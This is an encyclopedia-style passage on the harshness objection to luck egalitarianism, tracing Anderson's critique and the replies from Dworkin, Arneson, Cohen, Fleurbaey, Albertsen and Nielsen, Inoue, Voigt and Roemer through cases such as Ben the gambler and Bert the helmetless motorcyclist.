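# The harshness objection: what opportunity-based views owe people who squander their options

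## Fair options and bad outcomes: the ideas the objection rests on

The harshness objection is an argument in political philosophy against theories on which a society has treated its members fairly if each of them had fair options, whatever they did with those options. Critics say these theories give too little, or nothing, to people who lose food, shelter or medical care through their own imprudence, so some call it the abandonment objection. The best-known version is in Elizabeth Anderson's *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999).

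Theories of this kind set an opportunity-based target, which is met when people have adequate or fair options, whatever they achieve with them. A city health office, for instance, could aim to offer every resident a free vaccination within walking distance, or to have nine in ten residents take one. A resident who understands the offer but stays at home makes no difference to the first aim. He does set back the second, which gives the office a reason to pursue him by telephoning, sending a nurse or perhaps paying him. In *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare* (1989), Richard Arneson defined an opportunity as "a chance of getting a good if one seeks it", which leaves the person to decide whether to seek it.

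Suppose Ana and Ben each receive 100,000 at age 18, which is enough where they live to secure a home, food and medical care for life if they spend it carefully. They are equally healthy and able. Ana spends carefully and secures all three. Ben, who is informed, competent and under no pressure from anyone, gambles his share away, and at 30 he has no home and no money for medical care. The two had the same options at 18, and the question is whether anyone owes Ben anything at 30. The details about Ben matter because few people would regard the loss as simply his own doing if someone had lied to him about the odds or if he had been 14.

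### Why aim at options

In economics, welfarism ranks social arrangements by people's levels of utility alone, as Roemer and Trannoy (2014) define it in *Equality of Opportunity*. It ignores the process that led to those levels unless the levels themselves reveal it. A welfarist comparing Ana and Ben at 30 would consider that Ana has much and Ben has little, but not that Ben gambled. Defenders of opportunity-based targets think the gambling should count, for several reasons.

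One of these ideas is respect for choice. Arneson argued from cases in which nobody does anything wrong. Two people with the same tastes, abilities and resources gamble for high stakes, and one ends up rich and the other poor. Or two people could reach the same level of welfare with the same effort, but one pursues her own welfare while the other devotes herself to saving whales. Compensating the whale-saver in the name of equality would treat the life she chose as a misfortune. Arneson's general premise was that it is morally fitting to hold people responsible for the foreseeable consequences of their voluntary choices. He mostly asserted this premise rather than arguing for it, although the move from outcomes to opportunities depends on it and it is the main target of the harshness objection.

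Compensating people who squander their options may also be unfair to those who pay. In *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989), the Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined a man who buys his food at Fortnum's, an expensive London shop, because he cannot be bothered to walk to the street market. He needs far more money than other people to live as well as they do. Cohen argued that making up the difference would place an exploitative burden on them, and that egalitarians in particular should object. He was objecting to the unfairness to those who pay, not to inefficiency or the size of the budget. Ana would have a similar complaint, because she went without things to keep her money and would presumably be among those paying for Ben.

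Disagreement about how to live also makes some people wary of outcome targets. A government that aims at outcomes has to decide which ones count. If it counts steady work and good health, it ranks the life of a hermit or a mountaineer below that of a careful clerk, whatever the hermit thinks. Aiming at options instead lets the government leave most of that ranking to each person, which is what liberals mean when they ask for neutrality between conceptions of the good life. This neutrality is only partial, because somebody still has to decide which options belong in a fair share.

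### Functionings and capabilities

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gave the debate its terms for this contrast. In his 1979 lecture "Equality of What?" he asked which aspect of people's lives egalitarians should compare, and in answering he came to distinguish functionings from capabilities. A functioning is something a person actually is or does, such as being fed, housed or healthy. A capability is the real freedom to achieve a functioning, given one's abilities, means and surroundings. In the usual example, a monk who fasts and a labourer who cannot afford bread both lack the functioning of being fed, but only the labourer lacks the capability.

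Sen objected to measuring people's positions by their money or goods because people differ greatly in how much they can do with the same amount. Arneson, who agreed with him on this, described two men, Smith and Jones, who are alike except that Smith needs expensive crutches. If they have equal sums, Smith spends most of his on the crutches and Jones spends his on whatever he wants to do, so their capabilities are very unequal.

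A capability is the freedom to achieve something, not the achievement itself, so a capability target is opportunity-based, and Arneson grouped it with his own proposal. He disagreed with Sen about which capabilities matter. Most people have no reason to care whether they have the capability to trek to the South Pole or to eat at the most expensive restaurant in Omsk. Arneson doubted that anyone could identify the valuable capabilities without considering what the person herself would want after full reflection. Sen accepted an incomplete ranking. The dispute makes little difference for Ben, because a home and medical care would be on almost any list of valuable capabilities, including one based on his own considered preferences.

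The date does make a difference. At 18 Ben had the capability to be housed and to get treatment. At 30 he has lost it, because he could not get a home or a doctor even if he tried. So a capability target is met in his case if it applies at 18, but not if it applies at 30.

### Luck egalitarianism, from Dworkin to Cohen

The theories that Anderson attacked were influenced by John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which argued that a society should arrange its inequalities to benefit its worst-off members. According to Brouwer and Kloeg (2025) in *Luck egalitarianism*, a common complaint was that Rawls's theory requires transfers to people who are needy because of their own avoidable idleness. Luck egalitarians hold that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through no choice or fault of their own. Their view meets the complaint by making transfers depend on how people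 came to be badly off.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the first account of this kind in a two-part article of 1981, where he drew a distinction that later writers adopted. Option luck is the outcome of risks a person could have declined, which Dworkin called "deliberate and calculated gambles", and brute luck is the outcome of risks she could not have declined. Buying shares that lose their value is bad option luck, and being hit by an unpredictable meteorite is bad brute luck. In a more ordinary example from an essay in Boston Review, a truck runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, who suffers brute luck if he was on the crossing and option luck if he was jaywalking.

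Most luck egalitarians hold that governments should neutralise the effects of brute luck but not those of option luck. Ben's losses are clearly option luck. If a meteorite had destroyed his home and savings, and no insurance had been available, these theorists would have wanted him compensated. Insurance complicates the distinction, because a person who could have insured against a risk and declined has in effect taken a gamble. When everyone can buy affordable insurance against illness on equal terms, an uninsured illness starts to look like option luck too.

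Dworkin, Arneson and Cohen agreed that people should be equal in something and disagreed about what.

Dworkin wanted to equalise resources. In his thought experiment, as retold in the *Prospect* review of his later book *Sovereign Virtue*, everyone on a desert island starts with the same number of clamshells and bids for the island's goods. The division is equal if nobody would prefer another person's bundle to her own, and it stays equal if some people later grow richer by working while others choose leisure. Talents and disabilities also count as resources, but nobody can auction them, so Dworkin proposed that the state compensate people for the disadvantages they would have insured against if everyone had faced the same risk.

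Arneson wanted to equalise opportunity for welfare. He took welfare to be the satisfaction of the preferences a person would have after careful and informed reflection. Each person at the start of adult life faces a tree of possible choices, and each path through it has an expected level of welfare. Two people have equal opportunity when their most prudent paths have the same expected welfare, their second most prudent paths do too, and so on down the list, and when neither is at an unchosen disadvantage in the ability to pick a path and stick to it.

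Cohen proposed equal access to advantage, where advantage covers both resources and welfare. He described the aim as eliminating involuntary disadvantage, which is disadvantage that does not appropriately reflect the sufferer's own choices. He preferred "access" to "opportunity" because a weak or slow person may have the same opportunities as a strong and clever one and still be less able to benefit from them.

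The differences affect who receives help. In one of Cohen's examples, Paul loves photography, which he cannot afford, and Fred loves fishing, which is cheap. Paul dislikes fishing and could not have helped disliking it. Cohen would subsidise Paul's photography. On Cohen's reading, Dworkin cannot, because Paul could afford to fish as easily as Fred does. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Distributive Justice*, liberal theories of justice generally accept the results of free action except where those results depend on morally arbitrary factors, and they differ over which factors are arbitrary. Dworkin counts a person's talents as arbitrary, but mostly not her preferences. Cohen also counts preferences that she never chose and cannot now change.

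None of this helps Ben, because he did not suffer from low talent or from an expensive taste he could not get rid of. Cohen held that egalitarian justice does not require compensating people for disadvantages they could have avoided. He named gambling losses among the cases in which even the rival principle of equal opportunity for welfare requires no compensation.

Anderson later coined the name "luck egalitarianism" for the views she was criticising. According to David Miller's *The Incoherence of Luck Egalitarianism*, Cohen applied the name to himself in his last major work. Dworkin disavowed it in 2003, so a reply to Anderson on his behalf can begin by disputing her classification of him as a luck egalitarian.

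### Once at the start, or throughout life

A starting-gate view secures fair options only once, at the start of adult life. Arneson's 1989 proposal is an example. He allowed that people share equal opportunity "in an extended sense" if their opportunities were equal at some time and any later gap is due to voluntary choices or to negligence for which they are responsible. Ana and Ben share it in this sense at 30 and will still share it at 60. Anderson put both Arneson and Dworkin among the theorists who guarantee equality "only ex ante, before one has made any adult choices". Dworkin fits that description less well than Arneson, because his insurance scheme would pay out for misfortunes in midlife.

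Starting-gate views differ from luck egalitarianism in how they treat bad luck after the start. Suppose lightning strikes Ana at 25 and leaves her unable to work. Because she and Ben had equal prospects at 18, a pure starting-gate view offers her nothing more. Luck egalitarians regard her position as unjust, because she is now worse off than others through no choice or fault of her own. Arneson came to see this gap in his own theory. In a 1995 postscript, he called his earlier claim that any inequality remaining under equal opportunity lies within people's control "obviously false", and gave the example of a lightning bolt that hits Smith and misses Jones.

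He also borrowed a story from the political philosopher Brian Barry. In a society with deep class divisions, nurses have for years been secretly switching babies at random just after birth. Every newborn therefore briefly has the same prospects, before being placed in a rich family or a poor one. Arneson thought the switching made such a society somewhat more just, but still far from just. So he also described a stricter standard, which requires that everyone who behaves as prudently as one could reasonably expect actually reach the same level of welfare. He found it hard to say which standard was better. The stricter one would help Ana after the lightning but not Ben, who would have done as well as she did before the lightning had he been as careful.

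Other theories guarantee options throughout life, so society must restore a person's access to the basics each time she loses it. The leading example is Anderson's own view, democratic equality, which guarantees lifelong access to the capabilities needed to stand as an equal citizen. Such theories do not require society to give Ben his stake back, because they guarantee particular capabilities, and a person can have those with far less than 100,000 in the bank.

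### What Ben can claim at 30

The four verdicts below assume that Ben's society can afford whatever a view requires, and that nobody cheated him.

| View | What has to be equal or secure | What society owes Ben at 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal starting resources | The share each person holds at 18 | Nothing more. He had the same 100,000 as Ana. |
| Equal opportunity for welfare | The expected welfare of the life plans open to each person at 18, adjusted for ability to choose among them | Nothing more. His plans were as good as Ana's and he was as able to choose. |
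| Lifelong capability guarantee | Real access to the basics at every age | Access to housing and medical care that he can actually use, but not a new 100,000. |
| Target of achieved functionings | People's being housed, fed and in the best health that care can give them | A home that he lives in and treatment that he receives, however he lost the money. |

The claim that Ben is owed nothing more is about justice, and in particular about equality. Cohen distinguished what justice requires from what charity may lead people to do, and both he and Arneson treated equality as one value among several. Someone can accept that Ben has no claim based on equality and still want to pay for his doctor.

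The capability guarantee and the functionings target require different things if Ben turns help down. Suppose the city offers him a decent room at a rent he can afford, but Ben, sober and well informed, prefers to sleep outdoors. The city has met the capability guarantee, because he could take the room, but not the functionings target. An official responsible for meeting the target therefore has a reason to keep pressing him and, in the extreme case, to move him indoors against his will. Moving him would be paternalism, which means overriding a person's choice for her own good.

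## Anderson's charge and what exactly it claims

Anderson took her test for theories of equality from Dworkin, who held that the state should treat its citizens with equal respect and concern. She thought luck egalitarians fail this test because their reasons for refusing to help people with bad option luck disrespect those people, and their reasons for helping people with bad brute luck express pity for them as inferiors. The harshness objection is the first of these complaints. Anderson claimed that every version of luck egalitarianism fails in at least one of her cases, not that every luck egalitarian gets all of them wrong.

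Anderson's main target was the legal theorist Eric Rakowski, because his book *Equal Justice* (1991) stays closest to what she called the hard line. On this view, people who had an equal opportunity to take a risk must bear the foreseeable results if they take it. Losers have no claim on anyone else, and winners pay no redistributive tax on what they win.

### The driver at the roadside

In Anderson's best-known case, an uninsured driver negligently makes an illegal turn and hits another car. Witnesses tell the police who was at fault, and the police tell the ambulance crew. When the crew find that the driver has no insurance, they leave him to die by the road. Anderson argued that, on Rakowski's principles, the crew have done nothing unjust.

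No real ambulance service would work this way, if only because crews cannot judge fault reliably at the scene. Anderson saw that a defender of Rakowski might say this, and she continued the story. The crew rescue the driver, a hospital puts him on a respirator, and then a court finds that he caused the accident. His fault is now established, and on Rakowski's view he still has no claim of justice to further treatment. This part of the case matters more than the roadside scene because it shows that she objects to the principle, not to the difficulty of applying it.

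On this view, if the driver survived but lost his sight, a post office could justly turn away his guide dog, though it would have to admit the guide dogs of people born blind. Arneson had agreed with Rakowski that society need not accommodate people whose disabilities are their own fault. Anderson granted that such a system would cost too much to administer, but she thought that was irrelevant, as was the crew's uncertainty about fault.

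She also argued that the hard line sets no limit on how badly off a loser can become. Someone who has gambled away his share, as Ben did, could end up in a sweatshop or working off a debt for the rest of his life, and he would have no complaint of justice about either.

### Miners, mothers and lapsed insurance

In several of Anderson's other cases, nobody has been foolish. Rakowski held that anyone who builds a house in a flood plain, near the San Andreas fault or in tornado country has chosen the risk, since living elsewhere would nearly remove it. Anderson added the hurricane coasts and asked whether all Americans should crowd into Utah to qualify for disaster relief. Rakowski made an exception for places where the risk of natural disaster is no worse than average, counting the loss of property that people need for a moderately satisfying life there as bad brute luck. But the exception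 lapses once private insurance is on sale, so an uninsured family in an ordinary town would get no compensation either.

The same problem arises for police officers, firefighters, soldiers, farmers, fishers and miners, whose jobs carry higher than average risks of injury and death. Rakowski called accidents in such jobs "exemplary instances of option luck". On that view, an injured miner would have no claim to publicly subsidised care, and his dependants would have no claim to support. The state could justly leave a wounded volunteer soldier to pay for his own rehabilitation, though a conscript with the same wound could claim disability payments.

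People who look after children or sick relatives earn no market wage for it and have little time to earn one elsewhere. Nearly all of them are women, and those who depend on a man's income are exposed to exploitation and violence. Rakowski treated such care as a way of life that some people adopt from conviction and cannot expect others to fund. He also thought that two people's decision to have a child should not shrink everyone else's share of resources, so the child has a claim only on its parents. Most luck egalitarians reject this limit on the child's claim, since children do not choose their parents, but Anderson doubted that they had any basis for helping the mothers.

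Rakowski could reply that everyone should be able to buy insurance, so anyone who ends up destitute is at fault for not buying it. But a run of bad option luck can leave a parent unable to both pay all the premiums and feed the family. Anderson thought it rational, and even morally obligatory, for such a parent to drop some insurance and buy food. If disaster follows, the hard line treats her the same way as the driver.

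The miner and the mother chose freely and could foresee the risks, so they are responsible for the results in the luck egalitarian sense, but neither was imprudent. *Two-Level Luck Egalitarianism* (2020) accordingly distinguishes two objections. The harshness objection concerns the negligent, and the "discrimination objection" concerns people who end up worse off through morally acceptable choices.

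The separation is useful because a reply that works for the miner or the mother may not work for the driver. In *When Bad Things Happen to Good People*, Thaysen and Albertsen (2016) considered people who become disadvantaged by preventing someone else's disadvantage. They distinguished responsibility for creating a disadvantage from responsibility for distributing it. A firefighter who burns her hands carrying a child out of a house did not create the danger but shifted some of it from the child to herself, and a luck egalitarian might justify paying for her treatment on that ground. The driver and Ben created their own disadvantages. Their cases are probably less embarrassing for luck egalitarians than the firefighter's, since fewer people will sympathise, but they are harder to deal with inside the theory.

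Anderson thought Rakowski's rules were considerably harsher than those of the United States in the 1990s, which did not ration health care by fault and offered federal disaster relief in every region. It is less clear how far her charge extends beyond him. She argued that Dworkin's theory is no better than Rakowski's at protecting people from predatory markets once they have lost their share through bad option luck, and that Arneson's offers little to a cautious person whose option luck is terrible. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs proposed an unconditional basic income, which would help anyone who was destitute, but he conceded that the sustainable amount might be very low or even zero. She judged Cohen and the economist John Roemer most favourably because they object to the exploitative bargains that markets offer people who have lost everything, though she thought they neglected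 unpaid carers.

Christiano (1999) replied within months that luck egalitarians need not accept Anderson's description of their view. The reply has some merit, since Anderson reported that most of them are unwilling to take the hard line. Her cases show what follows from a theory that does nothing but hold people responsible for option luck, and most of the theories she surveyed do more than that.

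### Bert and his helmet

The French economist Marc Fleurbaey published a similar case four years before Anderson, in *Equal Opportunity or Equal Social Outcome?* (1995). Albertsen and Nielsen quote it at length in *What Is the Point of the Harshness Objection?* (2020). Bert, a motorcyclist, had a normal and balanced upbringing and freely adopted a reckless character. He owns a helmet and the law requires him to wear it, but he seldom does, because he enjoys the wind in his hair. One morning he dismisses his mother's warning about the helmet, and his careless driving then causes an accident that leaves him with serious head injuries. He will die without a costly operation, which he cannot afford because he has no health insurance. According to Fleurbaey, the principle of equal opportunity would not support any transfer to help him.

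Most of the details rule out an excuse. Bert cannot blame his childhood, he had access to a helmet, his mother reminded him of the danger, and nobody else caused the crash.

Fleurbaey (2007) returned to the case in *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets* with a more sympathetic rider, who goes without a helmet for a while just to feel the wind and has his accident at that moment. The later version does not mention a reckless character or careless driving. Fleurbaey then distinguished two possible reasons for our reluctance to let the rider bear the full cost. The first is that he has fallen below the threshold of a decent life, and one could argue that society should guarantee everyone that minimum whatever they have done. The second is that he was unlucky, since he did not choose a head injury and with even a little luck would have come to no harm. The appeal to a threshold works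 equally well for both riders, but the appeal to luck seems weaker for the original Bert, because a reckless man who seldom wears a helmet is fairly likely to be hurt eventually.

### The argument in premises

Put generally enough to cover any opportunity-based target, the objection runs as follows.

1. Society meets an opportunity-based target for a person once she has had fair options.
2. Some people who have had fair options lose basic functionings, such as being housed or being healthy, through choices for which they are responsible.
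3. The target then gives these people no claim to help.
4. Justice requires society to help them.
5. So the target is wrong, or it is incomplete as an account of what justice requires.

Premise 1 is close to a definition, but it leaves open when a person must have the options. Ben had them at 18 but not at 30, so the argument fails at the first step if access to housing is guaranteed for life. Luck egalitarianism treats Ben and Bert the same way a starting-gate view does, because their losses are option luck.

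Premise 2 requires only that such people could exist. Bert and the driver are meant to be examples, and anyone who rejects the premise has to explain why they are not really responsible. The argument concerns what a principle implies, so it is not enough to say that few real patients resemble them. Their rarity may still affect how much the objection should worry us. Voigt (2007), in *The Harshness Objection*, reformulated the objection to allow for the subtler parts of luck egalitarianism and concluded that the objection's proponents had overstated it.

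Premise 3 assumes that a set of options can be fair however severe the consequences of some of them. Bert could have worn his helmet or bought insurance. If that makes his options fair, he has no further claim. But someone might deny that his options are fair when riding without a helmet can mean going without surgery. On that view, society never gave Bert the fair options it owed him.

Premise 4, the argument's main moral claim, is that justice requires the help, so someone who thinks we should treat Bert out of kindness has not accepted it. The premise does not specify what the help consists of. Anderson did not think that society must compensate imprudent people for everything they lose. In one of her examples, a negligent driver injures her own leg and kills her son in the same accident. The son's death may cause her far more suffering than the leg would if surgeons refused to operate.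 Anderson holds that society owes the driver nothing for the death, even if grief takes her below some minimum level of welfare, but that it should not deny her the surgery, even if she would stay above that level without it. For Anderson, the premise therefore concerns particular goods such as medical care, not a guaranteed minimum of overall welfare.

The conclusion is that luck egalitarianism is either "wrong" or "incomplete", and a luck egalitarian who values things besides equality, as Arneson and Cohen did, may find it quite easy to accept that the view is incomplete. Anderson wanted the stronger conclusion that it is wrong, so she went on to attack the ways luck egalitarians had tried to soften it.

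### Abandonment or paternalism

People who object to abandoning the imprudent usually want the state to stop people from ruining themselves. Arneson pointed out that the capacities needed for responsible choice, such as foresight, perseverance and strength of will, depend partly on genes and on having had decent parents. He thought it sometimes unfair to hold people responsible for how responsible they are, and he concluded that the imprudent are entitled to some protection from their own choices, such as compulsory pension contributions. Van Parijs and Arneson both gave paternalistic reasons for paying a basic income monthly rather than as a lump sum at adulthood.

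Anderson argued that luck egalitarians who avoid harshness by requiring people to insure themselves end up insulting them. Modern welfare states make people insure against old age, illness, disability and disaster. In her view, luck egalitarians can justify this compulsion only on paternalistic grounds, so they are in effect telling citizens that they are "too stupid to run their lives". She thought it hard to see how people could accept such a justification and keep their self-respect. On her account, luck egalitarians must therefore either abandon the imprudent or help them for a reason that demeans them.

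The political philosopher Amy Gutmann offered two replies in comments on an earlier version of Anderson's article. The first is that luck egalitarians object to undeserved misfortune, so they should be able to say that some outcomes are so awful that nobody deserves them, not even a negligent driver. The second is that paternalism need not be insulting, since self-respecting people can vote for a seat-belt law because they know that they are sometimes thoughtless.

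Anderson accepted the spirit of both points but thought they led away from luck egalitarianism. Gutmann's point about awful outcomes requires distinguishing goods that society guarantees to everyone from goods that people may lose without compensation. Luck egalitarians don't make this distinction, because they aim to make up for undeserved losses of every kind within whatever they want to equalise. Seat belt laws restrict only a trivial liberty, but compulsory social insurance takes away much more, and citizens deserve a more dignified explanation for it than that the government knows their interests better than they do.

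The dilemma seems weaker than Anderson made it. A surgeon who operates on Bert while he begs for help does not override his wishes. The charge of paternalism fits measures taken in advance, such as making Bert buy insurance, but not rescue afterwards, which is what the driver at the roadside needs. A luck egalitarian who wants to rescue him still needs a reason, and Gutmann's claim that nobody deserves to die this way might supply one. Compulsory insurance can also be justified without paternalism, because if other people will pay for Bert's surgery, they have their own interest in making him contribute beforehand.

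Anderson's point about justification still holds. Two governments could run identical insurance schemes, one because it considers its citizens incompetent and the other because citizens owe each other basic security, and only the first would insult them. But this objection concerns the reasons for helping people, and it doesn't support the claim that luck egalitarians would leave them to die.

### Four readings of one complaint

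Albertsen and Nielsen pointed out that Bert's story leaves unclear what is wrong with abandoning him. The problem might be how badly he ends up, how unlikely the accident was, how trivial his wish to feel the wind in his hair was, or something else. They distinguished four objections that are usually grouped together as the harshness objection and argued that luck egalitarians can answer three of them.

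On one reading, Anderson's charge is that luck egalitarianism conflicts with what most people believe about particular cases. Norman Daniels, a philosopher of health care, gives the example of a skier who chose to ski and broke his leg. Daniels thought we have an obligation to fix the leg just because the skier cannot function normally otherwise. Read this way, the charge succeeds only if the intuition is widely shared and holds firm when the case changes. Luck egalitarians reply by adding a second patient. If a hospital can save a reckless driver or the pedestrian he hit, but not both, most people would save the pedestrian, so they seem to give responsibility some weight.

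This reply is weaker than its supporters suppose, because a person can consistently think that the pedestrian should be treated first and that the driver has a full claim to treatment if there is a bed for him too. Albertsen and Nielsen set this reading aside partly because an intuition does not explain what luck egalitarians have got wrong.

On the bad-outcomes reading, the complaint is that people end up terribly badly off, which no plausible theory of justice would permit. This reading assumes that severe suffering can create a claim by itself, however it came about. One answer is to revise the theory. Carl Knight, a luck egalitarian philosopher, proposed that people are owed the expected outcome of their choices, which would mean redistributing from lucky to unlucky people who took similar risks.

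Albertsen and Nielsen tested this on Bullet Bob, a professional Russian roulette player who uses very thin bullets, so that losers are more likely to survive with severe injuries than to die. Bob loses and is severely injured. The expected outcome of his career was dreadful, so giving him that outcome will not help him much. Other luck egalitarians add a second value to the theory, such as meeting basic needs or giving priority to the worst off, so they can say that Bob's injuries are not unjust but that there is still a strong moral reason to treat him. Albertsen and Nielsen considered this an adequate answer to a complaint about outcomes.

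On the **disproportionality** reading, Bert should bear some loss for his choice, but nothing like death. Fleurbaey noted that society treats injured criminals because it does not regard physical injury as an appropriate penalty, and he found the equal opportunity principle "rather primitive" by comparison. A critic who says this has already accepted that people should bear losses for their choices, and needs some idea of how large a loss fits which choice. The reading is therefore incompatible with Daniels's view that the skier should get his leg fixed regardless. It also does not help Bullet Bob, who lost about what he had staked, and may not help Ben, who gambled his whole share.

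Luck egalitarians can answer by adopting what the philosopher Serena Olsaretti called a principle of stakes, a rule for how much a person should gain or lose from a given choice. The idea of responsibility alone does not require that Bert lose his life rather than, say, pay a fine. Albertsen and Nielsen thought a suitable principle would fully answer the complaint about proportion.

Albertsen and Nielsen found the inconsistency reading the most important and most neglected, and they traced it to Anderson. On this reading, every reasonable egalitarian starts from the moral equality of persons, which requires the state to show each citizen equal respect and concern. Abandoning people in harsh circumstances fails to show them that respect and concern, even when the circumstances are their own fault. Luck egalitarians contradict the moral equality on which they base their view, because they either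 permit such abandonment or help these people in ways that conflict with it.

Adding a second value is no longer a good answer. If a luck egalitarian says that charity gives us reason to treat Bob although justice does not, he seems to confirm that his theory of justice does not by itself treat Bob as an equal. Pointing to the innocent pedestrian also fails, since the theory has to treat the driver as an equal even when no pedestrian is competing for the bed. Making people's burdens proportionate to their choices may not be enough either. Albertsen and Nielsen suggested that the state could do this exactly and still treat people disrespectfully in how it does so.

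Albertsen and Nielsen also used this reading to answer the Danish philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who had argued that Anderson's own ideal allows harsh outcomes. In his example, all the citizens of a republic live in the same miserable conditions and relate to each other as equals. A philanthropist offers everyone a vaccination that would make them much better off. The majority accept, but a small racial minority decline for religious reasons and then suffer stigma and a lower status. An ideal of equal relations seems to imply that the majority act unjustly in escaping their misery. Albertsen and Nielsen replied that this would be a problem for Anderson if she objected to bad outcomes as such, but that she objects to the disrespect shown in withholding easily available help.

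The inconsistency reading depends on the claim that abandonment is disrespectful even when people brought the harsh circumstances on themselves. Albertsen and Nielsen thought that luck egalitarians should reject this claim, and that many probably do but rarely give an argument. An account of respect would settle the matter, but Anderson did not supply a clear one. From her remarks on seat belts, Albertsen and Nielsen reconstructed a test: a policy is disrespectful if a reasonable and self-respecting person could not endorse it when she herself is its victim. They noticed that the test is fairly permissive. If a state may require seat belts, it would be odd to call it disrespectful for the same state, after a democratic vote and fair warning, to make people who ignore the rule pay for the resulting treatment. So the test condemns abandoning people, but not holding them responsible as such.

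The inconsistency reading may therefore be less separate from the others than Albertsen and Nielsen suggest. A critic asked why a bill is acceptable but a death at the roadside is not will presumably mention how terrible death is, or how far it exceeds the fault, and these are again the complaints about outcomes and proportion. The inconsistency reading adds a claim about where the requirement to help comes from. If helping the driver is part of treating him as an equal, it cannot be an optional addition from some other part of morality. Albertsen and Nielsen called the resulting challenge strong but not necessarily decisive. They concluded that luck egalitarians need either a principle of stakes that shows concern for everyone's suffering, including suffering people caused themselves, or an argument that abandonment is compatible with equal respect.

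### Inoue's reply

Inoue (2022), in *The Harshness Objection is Not (too) Harsh for Luck Egalitarianism*, tried to show that even the inconsistency reading fails. Moral equality is an abstract ideal that different theories can satisfy in different ways, so he first asked whether luck egalitarianism or Anderson's own view fits it worse. He also restricted the objection to deontological luck egalitarians, for whom justice concerns how people treat each other. Consequentialist luck egalitarians use the theory to rank states of affairs, and he thought a charge of disrespect does not apply to them directly.

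He then argued that such luck egalitarians would not abandon the driver. They hold people responsible only when those people can choose rationally and have a reasonable option available. No rational person, he said, would find it reasonable to drive recklessly if lacking insurance meant death. Luck egalitarians who judge responsibility by what society can reasonably expect of people would therefore reject a health system that imposed ruinous consequences on the careless. They could support seat-belt laws on the same basis, since driving without a seat belt is not a choice important enough to be protected as a matter of justice.

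This may not work. Responsibility usually requires that a person had a reasonable alternative to what she did, and the driver had one, because he could have driven carefully. Inoue asks instead whether the option he took was reasonable. If people are responsible only for reasonable choices, hardly anyone is responsible for a seriously imprudent one, and the theory no longer holds people responsible in the cases where it was supposed to matter. More charitably, Inoue may mean that the penalty must be one that reasonable people would attach to careless driving. That is plausible, but it adds a principle of stakes, which is the revision Albertsen and Nielsen asked for, so it does not show that the revision was unnecessary.

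Inoue based the comparison on Lippert-Rasmussen's republic. He argued that if Anderson's view condemns the majority for getting vaccinated, it disrespects people who made a prudent decision, whereas luck egalitarians would let the decision stand. He concluded that luck egalitarianism is more coherent. A defender of Anderson could answer that the majority act unjustly by stigmatizing the unvaccinated, not by getting vaccinated. Even if the comparison favours luck egalitarians, it shows only that Anderson's view has a similar problem.

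Inoue answered the case of Bullet Bob in two ways. Society may ban Russian roulette because no reasonable person standard would protect that option. Alternatively, society may permit it because some people authentically want that life, in which case leaving Bob untreated respects his choice. Ben's case falls between Bob's and the driver's, since many reasonable people gamble but few of them stake everything they have. Under Inoue's reply, whether Ben gets a doctor depends on whether society can reasonably hold a competent adult responsible for a bet of that size.

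## When is a loss a person's own responsibility?

Premise 2 was that some people lose housing, health or other basic functionings through choices they are responsible for. Anderson's driver and Fleurbaey's Bert look like such people, but a luck egalitarian can ask why they were careless. If their carelessness was partly bad luck, then so were their injuries, and luck egalitarians already hold that society should make up for bad luck. A luck egalitarian who replies this way accepts what the argument implies about fully responsible people, but thinks there are far fewer of them than the critics assume.

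### Luck in the ability to choose

Arneson's definition of equal opportunity takes account of people's unequal ability to choose. Suppose the prudent choice depends on a calculation. One person does it easily, another with great discomfort, and a third cannot do it at all. Acting on the answer may also mean resisting a temptation, and people differ in their natural ability to do that.

In Arneson's simplest case, people differ only in willpower. Two workers try equally hard, in good faith, to save for old age, and the weaker-willed one saves less. He held that they have true equal opportunity only if society has adjusted for the difference, so that equal good-faith efforts would give both the same expected welfare. The adjustment need not be money. For example, guardrails at the cliff edges in a national park save some inattentive visitors, though they do nothing for alert ones.

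Arneson's point has an awkward consequence for anyone who uses it against the harshness objection. In a park without guardrails, an inattentive walker who falls can say that society never allowed for his inattention. Once the guardrails are up, he loses that excuse, and a walker who climbs over them has no claim left under Arneson's standard. People therefore have fewer excuses in a just society than in an unjust one. Anderson's complaint is about the society that luck egalitarians recommend, where people would have the fewest excuses.

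Arneson also admitted that it is hard to tell how much prudence we can reasonably expect of someone. Some of a person's prudence is inborn, and some comes from working on her own character, for which she deserves credit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck*, even a person's effort might be inseparable from his talent. A child who finds arithmetic easy will probably practise it more, and it is not obvious how much credit he deserves for practising.

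### Partial responsibility

Voigt turned these observations into a general reply in *The Harshness Objection*. Luck egalitarians care about how unequal brute luck influences people's choices, and in real life it nearly always has some influence. She therefore thought that luck egalitarians would probably have to provide at least partial compensation in every real case. The driver may have had poor schooling or a bad night's sleep, and each such factor means that some of the loss is due to luck rather than choice.

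Partial compensation requires a way to divide the loss. Anderson reports that Rakowski would use scientific studies to estimate how much of a patient's risk came from involuntary causes, such as faulty genes, and how much from voluntary ones, such as a fatty diet. He would then reduce the public contribution to the patient's care by the voluntary share.

Voigt objected that partial compensation may not prevent a catastrophe. Suppose Bert's operation costs 60,000 and officials judge him 70 per cent responsible. Society offers 18,000, Bert cannot raise the other 42,000, and he dies, as he would have with no help. Partial compensation works better for losses that come in degrees, such as lost income, than for the life-or-death cases critics care about most.

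Voigt's other worry concerned pure option luck, where the victim has no excuse. She argued that a consistent luck egalitarian must regard any help for the victim as unjust, even help that takes nothing from anyone else. If Ben is such a victim, and a clinic has a dose of medicine that only he needs and that will expire tonight, then on her account the luck egalitarian must say that giving it to him would be unjust.

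This seems too strong for some versions of the view. Someone who holds only that it is unjust to be worse off through no choice or fault of one's own can give Ben the dose, since doing so makes nobody worse off. The unwelcome result follows only if people ought to bear the bad consequences of their choices, so that sparing them is wrong. Many luck egalitarians talk as if they believed this, but they could drop the claim. Voigt considered three strategies for meeting her two worries and concluded that each would either violate basic luck egalitarian principles or infringe individual liberty.

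### Roemer's types and ranks

Roemer proposed a procedure for deciding how responsible people are. In a Boston Review essay, he applied it to smokers who develop lung cancer.

In Roemer's proposal, society first lists the factors beyond a person's control that affect whether they smoke. His sample list is age, ethnicity, gender and occupation. People who match on every factor form a type, such as 60-year-old white women who are college professors or 60-year-old black men who are steelworkers. Within each type, some people have smoked for longer than others. Roemer regarded this distribution as a characteristic of the type, for which no individual is responsible. He attributed a person's place within it to their own choice, because the list accounts for everything that society considers beyond their control.

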